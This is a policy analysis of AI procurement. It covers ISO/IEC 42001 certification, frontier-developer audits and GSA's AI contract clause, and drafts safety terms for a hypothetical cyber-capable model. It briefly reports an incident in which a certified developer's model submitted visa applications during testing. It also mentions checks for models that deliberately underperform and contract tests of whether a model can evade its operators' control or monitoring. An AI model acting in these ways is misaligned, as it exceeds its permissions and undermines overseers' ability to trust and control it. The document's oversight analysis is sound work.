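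Criminal investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that it affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, and mentions a British report that found that the implants ruptured at twice the rate of others.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. It did have a duty to act on evidence that a product might not comply.

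A French appeal court was stricter in 2021. According to DW, it held that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The court upheld TÜV's liability to 13,456 women and rejected the claims of another 6,205, who could not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The successful claimants were awarded €3,000 each, about €40 million in total.

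TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reports that France's top court later quashed all or part of the 2021 appeal judgments and sent the case to a court in Lyon. TÜV stresses that PIP defrauded it too, and that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the top court nevertheless confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control.

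PIP is a single case, famous because it went badly wrong, so it can't show how often a product is dangerous despite a certified quality system. PIP also committed deliberate fraud, whereas the developer in the running case could pass its audit without hiding anything.

TÜV had an easier job than an AI certifier in one respect. Regulators had approved a particular gel, so anyone who opened an implant could have tested whether it contained that gel. No authority has approved a maximum success rate for people who use a model to attack computer systems, so an AI certifier would have no limit to test against unless a contract or law set one.

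The gel purchases do have a close counterpart in AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how much computing power a developer has and how the developer uses it. Those records could reveal an undisclosed large training run or internal model, much as the purchase records could have revealed the missing gel.

### An incident at a certified developer

Anthropic has been certified against ISO/IEC 42001 since January 2025. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, October 2026). The incident prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to disclose such incidents.

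The incident shows that a certified developer's model can take actions that have effects outside the company before the model is on sale. It doesn't show that Anthropic breached the standard or that its certifier made a mistake, because a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 even if its models sometimes misbehave. Anthropic's announcement of its certificate didn't state its scope, so the auditors may never have examined how the company tests unreleased models.

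Anthropic might have had more incidents without certification, or responded to this one more slowly, so a single incident is not evidence that certification does nothing. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare certified developers with similar uncertified ones, and there are few of those. IBM is also certified, according to CEPA. If nearly every likely bidder is certified, certification won't help an agency choose between them.

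An agency could still learn something by asking Anthropic whether the certified system covers the team that ran the test, and what the company changed afterwards. If the system does not cover that team, the certificate has no bearing on the incident.

### Audits designed for frontier developers

Homewood and colleagues propose outside reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper appeared in May 2025. The reviewer could use anything from published policies and organisation charts to staff interviews, codebases and monitoring systems. In the running case, the reviewer could check whether outsiders tried to get past the filter before release, whereas a certifier would examine that release only if it was in the certifier's sample.

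The proposal ranges from a minimal review to a comprehensive one. In the most minimal version, the reviewer sees only documents on how the company intends to govern itself. The company then announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found. This would be no more useful to an agency than a certificate, and perhaps less, since a company has to pass to get a certificate. The comprehensive version uses technical evidence, repeats the review every 12 months, publishes a summary, and delays certain actions until the company complies in key areas.

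Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly on compliance reviews and on protecting secrets, but poorly on AI expertise. Organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. The specialist AI audit firms that work with ISO/IEC 42001 mostly know products built on models, and they are rated poorly on handling sensitive information. That low rating weakens the argument that secrets are safest with the certifier, although a certifier that also does security audits for large companies may be better prepared. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining firms with different strengths.

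Like a certificate, a compliance review does not show that the framework is adequate. If the framework sets the limit at 50 per cent and the result is 45, the developer complies, even if that limit is too high. If a commitment is vague, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the company kept it. Homewood and colleagues warn that a compliance review could become box-ticking.

Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the developer. For example, a company's best-known product may be well protected while an internal model with wider permissions is not.

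They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 is a limited audit of a particular system. AAL-2 also covers the company's practices and gives auditors much deeper access. AAL-3 involves several years of continuous oversight, and AAL-4 aims to rule out deliberate deception by the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

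| Review | What the reviewer sees | Tests of the model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | None required | About 17.5 auditor days for a developer with several roles and 150 people in scope |
| Compliance review, as proposed by Homewood and colleagues | From published policies to internal systems, depending on the version | Possible, but not the main purpose | Depends on the version |
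| AAL-1, as proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning and limited internal information | The auditor's own tests, including with some filters switched off | A few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2, as proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Full safety arguments, decision records, past incidents, computing records and staff from several teams | A repeat of some of the company's tests, and extensive red-teaming | Months at least |

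The most useful method for the developer in the running case is the AAL-2 requirement that auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests. An auditor who reran part of the cyberattack trial might discover that it had only 20 people in each group. The auditor would also check whether the model was deliberately underperforming and whether the tested model was the one the agency would receive.

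Even an AAL-2 audit might not have caught PIP. Brundage and colleagues write that their lower audit levels can detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, so no audit available now would reliably expose a developer that set out to deceive.

There are other reasons for caution. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a shortage of robust tools, metrics, standards and skills for auditing AI. An auditor asked to judge whether 50 per cent is an acceptable limit would have little agreed science to rely on. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that evaluate models and could win some of the audit work. Unless someone else pays for audits, these auditors would have the same incentives as those in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and an independent body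 to oversee auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so a two-year federal contract signed in January 2027 would be at least half over before the agency could read the first one. The agency would also have to find out whether the auditor had evaluated the developer's limits or only checked that the developer followed them.

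The White House has obtained an earlier but weaker commitment. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

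The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. A company might try to meet the commitment by giving its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certifier a new contract. An agency shouldn't treat a company's hiring of an auditor as evidence of safety, but by early 2027 it could ask each company for the auditor's name, instructions and deadline.

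### Accepting the certificate for part of the review

An agency could accept a certificate as evidence of governance and record-keeping, and have someone with relevant expertise review the thresholds, tests and safeguards.

| Part of the framework | Accept the certificate? | What the reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, approvals and internal audits | Yes, if the scope covers the model's development | The names of the people who can stop a release |
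| Control of documents and records | Yes, with the same condition | The date on which the developer adopted each limit |
| Response to incidents | In part | Incidents involving internal and unreleased models |
| Thresholds | No | The limit of 50 per cent and the reasons for it |
| Tests | No | The design, size and full results of the cyberattack trial |
| Safeguards | No | The red team's skills, time, access and results |

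Manimbo and Sigman, who work for Schellman, which sells certification to companies including Anthropic and AWS, describe a similar role for certification in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026). Asked about public-sector contracts, they call ISO/IEC 42001 "a foundational governance structure that can be expanded" and expect federal bodies to add requirements. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for assessing AI that controls physical machines, leaves the auditor's finding on conformity unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the system.

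Trout and colleagues propose a similar approach for insurers. An insurer would consider which standards a customer has been audited against and use the audit report to speed up its decision, but it would also ask about the customer's safeguards and conduct or require performance tests and red-teaming. An insurer that relied on the audit alone could have to pay for losses from risks that nobody had measured.

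Partial acceptance has drawbacks too. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to understand a company's governance to know how far to trust its other information. A reviewer who saw only the trial report might not learn that the sales team had written it. The agency could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to share the certifier's full audit report with the reviewer. An official might also be less inclined to question a weak threshold because the developer has already passed the certifier's audit.

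Certification may also save agencies little work. Checking that a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records is the easier part of the review, and a contracting officer could do some of it with a checklist. Agencies would still need specialists, whom they lack, to review the thresholds, tests and safeguards. CEPA notes that small developers may struggle with the cost of certification, so an agency that wanted them to bid would have to accept the underlying records instead of a certificate.

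Agencies short of specialists could share a review. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and shorter or redacted versions to others. If eight agencies wanted the model in the running case, one team could examine the cyberattack trial and give all eight its conclusion and any conditions. The developer would then show its most sensitive results to only one group, an advantage that was among the best arguments for relying on a certifier.

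A shared conclusion would need an expiry rule, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. Under that rule, a finding based on the 45 per cent result would lapse if the developer gave the model better hacking tools, even if the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was valid for another two years.

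## How to write a standard into a contract

An agency that accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for part of its review still needs contract terms for the rest. If those terms cite a standard, the drafter must choose the verb that states the obligation, the edition, the passages that bind the supplier and the evidence that will show compliance. The General Services Administration (GSA) made all of these choices in 2026 while writing a clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001, and changed several of them.

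### How GSA cited the AI RMF

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply several kinds of documents at the government's request, including system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines".

Under this wording, an agency would have received very little from the developer in the running case, whose model raised people's success rate in a simulated cyberattack from 20 to 45 per cent. The list covered "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a contractor could argue that it never had to write anything new. GSA didn't specify a version of the AI RMF or name any of its 72 subcategories, so the developer could send the memo in which a manager accepted the remaining risk and call it consistent with the framework. An agency that wanted the trial results would do better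 to use another item on the list, which didn't mention the AI RMF and covered any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's risks.

Other parts of the draft were much stricter. A contractor would have 72 hours to report a security incident and seven days to report a change that weakened the system's safety guardrails. The government could run its own automated tests at any time, including safety tests, and suspend use of the system until the contractor fixed any problems. If an agency ended the contract because the system broke the "Unbiased AI Principles", which called for truthful and nonpartisan answers, the contractor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system, a penalty GSA did not attach to the AI RMF item.

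Suppliers objected mainly to the strict parts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) objects that the definition of an AI system is too broad, that contractors would be responsible for AI services they neither own nor operate, and that the government could test systems against secret benchmarks. It also calls "ideological dogmas" too subjective a term for a contract. It does not object to the AI RMF wording, probably because almost any supplier could satisfy it.

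GSA released the draft on 6 March and at first allowed comments only until 20 March, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April. A second draft followed on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions in it, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a violation before termination. These didn't satisfy everyone, and Palantir, for example, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

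GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause has an effective date of 19 October and remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rule. GSA also planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the set of standing contracts through which many agencies buy. Anyone who wants to copy the AI RMF wording from the March draft should first check whether GSA kept it.

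Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the final clause, but the clause still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods tied to those principles. A contract that cites a subcategory of the AI RMF could have the same problem if NIST deletes or renumbers that subcategory.

### The verb

The verb determines what a supplier would have to do to break the clause.

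| Wording | What it requires | What the developer in the running case could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall consider the AI RMF" | Reading it and thinking about it | Deliver on day 30 with a note that it read the framework |
| "Shall maintain a safety framework consistent with the AI RMF" | Not contradicting it | Deliver, pointing to its written limit of a 50 per cent success rate |
| "Shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023" | Meeting every requirement in the standard | Deliver, if a manager accepts the risk under the company's own criteria |
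| "Shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and, in addition, shall..." | Meeting the standard and the contract's own terms | Deliver only if it also meets the added terms |

The phrase "conform to" works only with a document that contains requirements. If a clause requires a supplier to "conform to the AI RMF", a supplier that applied only a few subcategories could claim to conform, because NIST accepts that organisations will apply only some of the framework.

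Drafters can also weaken a duty by requiring only an effort to meet it. In March, GSA wanted contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were truthful. The June draft dropped the reference to efforts and required contractors to ensure truthfulness. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that no language model can guarantee true answers. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts".

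The coalition was right about truthfulness, which no supplier fully controls. A frontier safety clause should use "shall" for actions the developer does control, which are running a trial, sending the agency the results and holding back a delivery. It should use "reasonable efforts" only for results, such as preventing every misuse of a model.

### The edition

A dated citation, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", fixes the text on the day the parties sign. Citing the latest edition keeps the contract up to date, but it commits the supplier to text that hasn't been written yet and lets an outside body change the agency's contract. Texas accepted that risk when it tied a legal defence to the most recent Generative AI Profile.

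GSA has used both approaches. Its June draft cited an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo on AI "and successor requirements", while its final clause defines open-source components by reference to Revision 5 of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The June draft also misquoted the memo. It used the term "LLM Impact Assessment", but the memo's term is "AI Impact Assessment", as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out. A supplier could use such a mismatch to argue that the duty doesn't exist.

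For the AI RMF, a dated citation is safer while NIST is revising the framework, because the new version might not contain the sentence about ceasing development. Version 1.0 is free, so the drafter can attach it to the contract. To keep the citation from becoming outdated, the contract can give both sides 60 days after a new edition appears to decide whether to adopt it, and keep the old edition in force until they agree.

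Attaching the text is even more important for AI 800-1, because NIST could withdraw the January 2025 draft or replace it with a document that covers only measurement, and the parties might then disagree about what the citation means. If the contract includes the relevant pages, they bind the supplier whatever NIST does. A drafter who needs only a few of the draft's recommendations could instead copy them into the contract without citing AI 800-1.

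### Which recommendations become mandatory

A contract clause saying that "should" means "shall" in the cited document would make some passages impossible to obey. Manage 1.3 of the AI RMF lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a risk, but a developer can't both avoid a risk and accept it. Measure 2.2 says that the people in an evaluation represent the relevant population. If an agency read this strictly, the participants in a cyberattack trial would have to be criminals.

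Other passages would be no more useful if a contract made them mandatory. AI 800-1 often recommends that developers "consider" something, such as a larger margin of safety. A developer could meet that requirement by briefly considering a larger margin and deciding against it.

Choosing a few recommendations and rewriting each as an action with a deadline and a record works better. For example, AI 800-1 recommends comparing a red team's skills, resources and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile. A contract could require the developer to give the agency that comparison in writing ten days before delivery. This takes more work than converting every recommendation into a requirement, but the developer knows what it has to do and the reviewer can check whether it was done.

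The drafter also has to check the chosen duties against the rest of the contract. Under GSA's March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's discretionary policies. GSA was probably thinking of companies that object to some government uses of their models. But blocking hacking requests is also a discretionary policy, so a developer could break this clause by keeping a safeguard that another clause required.

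According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause overrides conflicting contractor policies. A frontier safety framework is a contractor policy, so an agency that wants the framework's safeguards to apply should state in the contract that they prevail over any general duty to answer requests, perhaps with an exception for the agency's own authorised security work.

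### Who holds the evidence

The company that signs a federal contract often didn't train the model. It may resell access to the model or build a product on it, and have no right to see the developer's test results. GSA's June draft therefore required contractors to pass its terms down the whole supply chain, including to developers that might not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

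The June draft let a contractor show due care by either passing the terms on or getting a written attestation from the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither would work, because the big model providers sell on fixed terms and don't write attestations for individual customers. It wanted GSA to accept security reports and certificates that the providers already publish, such as ISO 27001 certificates. Those would be reasonable evidence that a provider protects customers' data, but they don't show how much a model helps an attacker.

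The coalition's other suggestion suits a frontier safety clause better. GSA could negotiate terms directly with the frontier companies and publish a list of those it has accepted. A small contractor would then only have to name the model it uses, and a single review could serve every agency.

GSA's final clause, by contrast, requires contractors to pass it on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense in a clause about protecting data, but a clause about catastrophic risk has to bind the model's developer, because only the developer can test a model during training or decide not to release it. If a cloud company ran the model on its own computers and the developer never handled government data, a safety clause that copied GSA's rule might not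 apply to the developer.

### Why NIST SP 800-171 can be scored

Defence contracts show how to turn a NIST document into a standard that a supplier can fail. The cybersecurity standard in those contracts, NIST SP 800-171, has 110 requirements. Because the list is fixed, an assessor can mark each requirement as met or not met and calculate a score that is roughly comparable across suppliers.

Even so, the 2022 survey that Schoemaker cites showed that suppliers' own scores were unreliable. The Department of Defense has since moved towards outside assessment through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. If self-assessment was unreliable for 110 fairly concrete requirements, an agency shouldn't expect a developer's signed statement that it "manages catastrophic risk" to be more accurate.

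A drafter can't copy this scoring method for the AI RMF by counting subcategories, because NIST's text supports two ways of counting them. A supplier that applies 20 of the 72 subcategories might score 20 out of 72, or 20 out of 20 if the other 52 don't suit its business.

The count could also rank a reckless developer above a careful one. Under Measure 2.6, the remaining risk must not exceed the developer's own tolerance. A result of 45 per cent therefore passes for the developer with a limit of 50 per cent but fails for the cautious developer, which excludes any model that doubles people's success rate. If both passed everything else, the first would score 72 and the second 71. SP 800-171 avoids most of this problem because suppliers don't write its 110 requirements.

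A fixed list for frontier developers is possible, but somebody outside the company would have to set the limits. For a defence purchase, the drafter should also check the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, and any rules the department has issued under it, for security requirements on AI suppliers. These can make a model harder to steal, which matters for catastrophic risk, but a paying customer could still use a well-protected model to help attack a hospital.

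### Consensus standards and paid texts

Agencies aren't entirely free to write their own standards. OMB Circular A-119 states a federal preference for consensus standards developed by outside bodies, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchases, governs how contracts cite outside documents. A supplier could cite that preference to argue that an agency should accept ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands instead of setting its own capability thresholds.

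The agency's best justification for writing its own capability thresholds is that ISO/IEC 42001 has none. The drafter should put that reason in the contract file, with a list of the subjects the standard omits, and have a lawyer check the approach against the current text of the circular and the FAR. A contract that uses ISO/IEC 42001 and adds the missing terms will probably be easier to defend than one that ignores the standard.

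Even a small supplier can easily afford ISO/IEC 42001, but a journalist, a losing bidder or a member of Congress would also have to buy it to find out what the contract requires. The agency can attach NIST's documents to the contract, but copyright prevents it from doing the same with the ISO/IEC text.

An agency can reduce the problem by writing the most important duties into the contract in its own words and citing ISO/IEC 42001 only for the management system around them. It should also buy its reviewer a copy of the standard, because the reviewer can't otherwise check a supplier's claim about what a clause requires.

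### Three clauses for the running case

Suppose the developer in the running case signs the contract itself, so that nobody has to pass the terms on. The shortest clause an agency might use cites only the AI RMF:

> The Contractor shall maintain a safety framework consistent with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

The developer could deliver its model on day 30 with a ten-page policy, its limit of 50 per cent and a memo accepting the remaining risk. A reviewer could reject the delivery if there was no policy, or perhaps if the policy contradicted the AI RMF outright. But the reviewer could not reject the model for more than doubling people's success rate, and might never learn of the increase, because the clause doesn't entitle the agency to any test results.

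An agency could instead require certification:

> The Contractor shall hold a current ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certificate from an accredited certification body, with a scope that includes the training, internal use and release of the model.

The developer could deliver the certificate with the model. A reviewer could reject a certificate that had expired, came from an unaccredited firm, or covered only the government sales team. This improves on the AI RMF clause, and a contracting officer could do most of the checking without a specialist. But a reviewer who somehow learned about the 45 per cent still couldn't use it to refuse the model.

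The strongest version uses ISO/IEC 42001 as a floor and adds the agency's own terms.

| Subject | Contract wording | What a reviewer could reject |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The Contractor shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in training, using and releasing the model, and shall show this with an accredited certificate or equivalent records. | A certificate that leaves out training |
| Harms | The Contractor shall assess whether the model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, and whether it could evade its operators' control. | A framework with no test of whether the model can get around monitoring |
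| Threshold | For each harm, the Contractor shall set a measurable limit before testing begins and give its reasons. The agency may reject a limit. For cyberattacks, the limit shall be a gain of no more than ten percentage points in the trial in Attachment A. | The limit of 50 per cent, or any limit dated after the trial |
| Tests | In that trial, the Contractor shall treat the limit as exceeded unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is below it. | A trial with 20 people in each group |
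| Decision | If a model exceeds a limit, the Contractor shall tell the agency within five working days. It shall not deliver the model until outside testers, whom the agency has approved, have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. | Delivery on day 30 with only a manager's approval |
| Evidence | Ten working days before delivery, the Contractor shall give the agency's reviewer the dated limits, the full design and results of each test, and the outside testers' skills, time and access. | A summary that omits the 45 per cent |

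The developer's gain of 25 points is well above the limit in the floor clause. If the trial had 200 people in each group, the confidence interval runs from about 16 to 34 points, so even the lowest plausible gain is too high. The developer can still make the sale if outside testers fail to get past its filter on hacking requests. If it hired the testers before the trial, it might deliver on day 30.

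The wording on tests removes the advantage of running a small trial. With only 20 people in each group, the developer could otherwise report that it found no significant effect. Under the floor clause, the same result counts as exceeding the limit because the confidence interval extends above ten points. The agency doesn't have to prescribe a sample size, since a developer has a reason to recruit enough people to pass.

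A reviewer would still need expertise to judge the limits for the other harms and to approve the outside testers. The contract at least gives the reviewer the right to object, and the agency should use that right before awarding the contract where possible, because bidders can't price a limit they haven't seen. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made a similar complaint about GSA's June draft, which left the contracting officer to fill in the maximum share of the contract's value that a supplier might owe in removal costs.

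The floor clause also places the decision before delivery, when the agency has the most power. After delivery, staff depend on the model, and removing it costs money. GSA's final clause caps a supplier's liability for removal costs after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order, so on a $2 million order the agency could recover at most $500,000. But GSA kept the right to suspend use of a model at any time, and a safety clause should include the same right in case someone defeats the safeguards later.

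### What the floor clause costs

The trial is expensive even for a harmless model. If 20 per cent of people succeed whether or not they use the model, a developer would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gain is below ten percentage points. At an assumed $1,000 per participant, the trial would cost $500,000 before staff time. A large frontier developer could afford this, but the expense might deter a small company from bidding.

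An agency can avoid much of that cost by starting with cheap automated tests. If these show that a model can't complete even the easy parts of an attack, the contract could excuse the developer from the human trial. The agency could also limit the clause to companies that train frontier models, perhaps using the computing threshold in California's SB 53. A ten-person firm that builds a scheduling tool on somebody else's model would then only have to identify the model, and the agency would rely on the evidence the model's developer had already supplied. Accepting records in place of a certificate saves small developers the certifier's fees, but the agency has to check the records itself.

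Even large suppliers may resist terms that no other customer asks for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that GSA's March draft would push the government towards special versions of AI products, which could cost more and do less than commercial ones. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased timetable in its comments on the June draft. Phasing would also suit a safety clause. The duties to set limits and share results could start at once, and outside tests six months later, when more testers might be available.

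A fixed limit can also become outdated. Ten points above what people achieve without AI may be a sensible limit this year, but if every good model exceeds it in 2028, the agency will have to send them all for outside testing or start granting waivers. Developers may also learn which tasks are in the trial and train their models to do badly on them. GSA's March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, which would help prevent this, though the Chamber objected to tests that suppliers couldn't see. A fair compromise would be to publish the method and the limit but not the tasks.

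The numerical limit should be in an attachment that the parties review every six months, with the old limit in force until they agree on a new one. The supplier will usually want a higher limit, so the agency needs someone at the review who understands the evidence. If it has no such person, it could borrow an evaluator from NIST's AI centre, which already has an agreement with GSA to support AI procurement.

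The floor clause covers only delivery to the agency. The developer could delay the federal delivery for outside testing and release the same model to the public the same day. An agency could extend the condition to every release, which would do far more to prevent an attack on a hospital, but then a single customer would control the company's release schedule. Few developers would accept that for one contract. They might accept it if most federal agencies used the same clause and shared the review, because they would lose much more business by refusing and would have to pass the tests only once.
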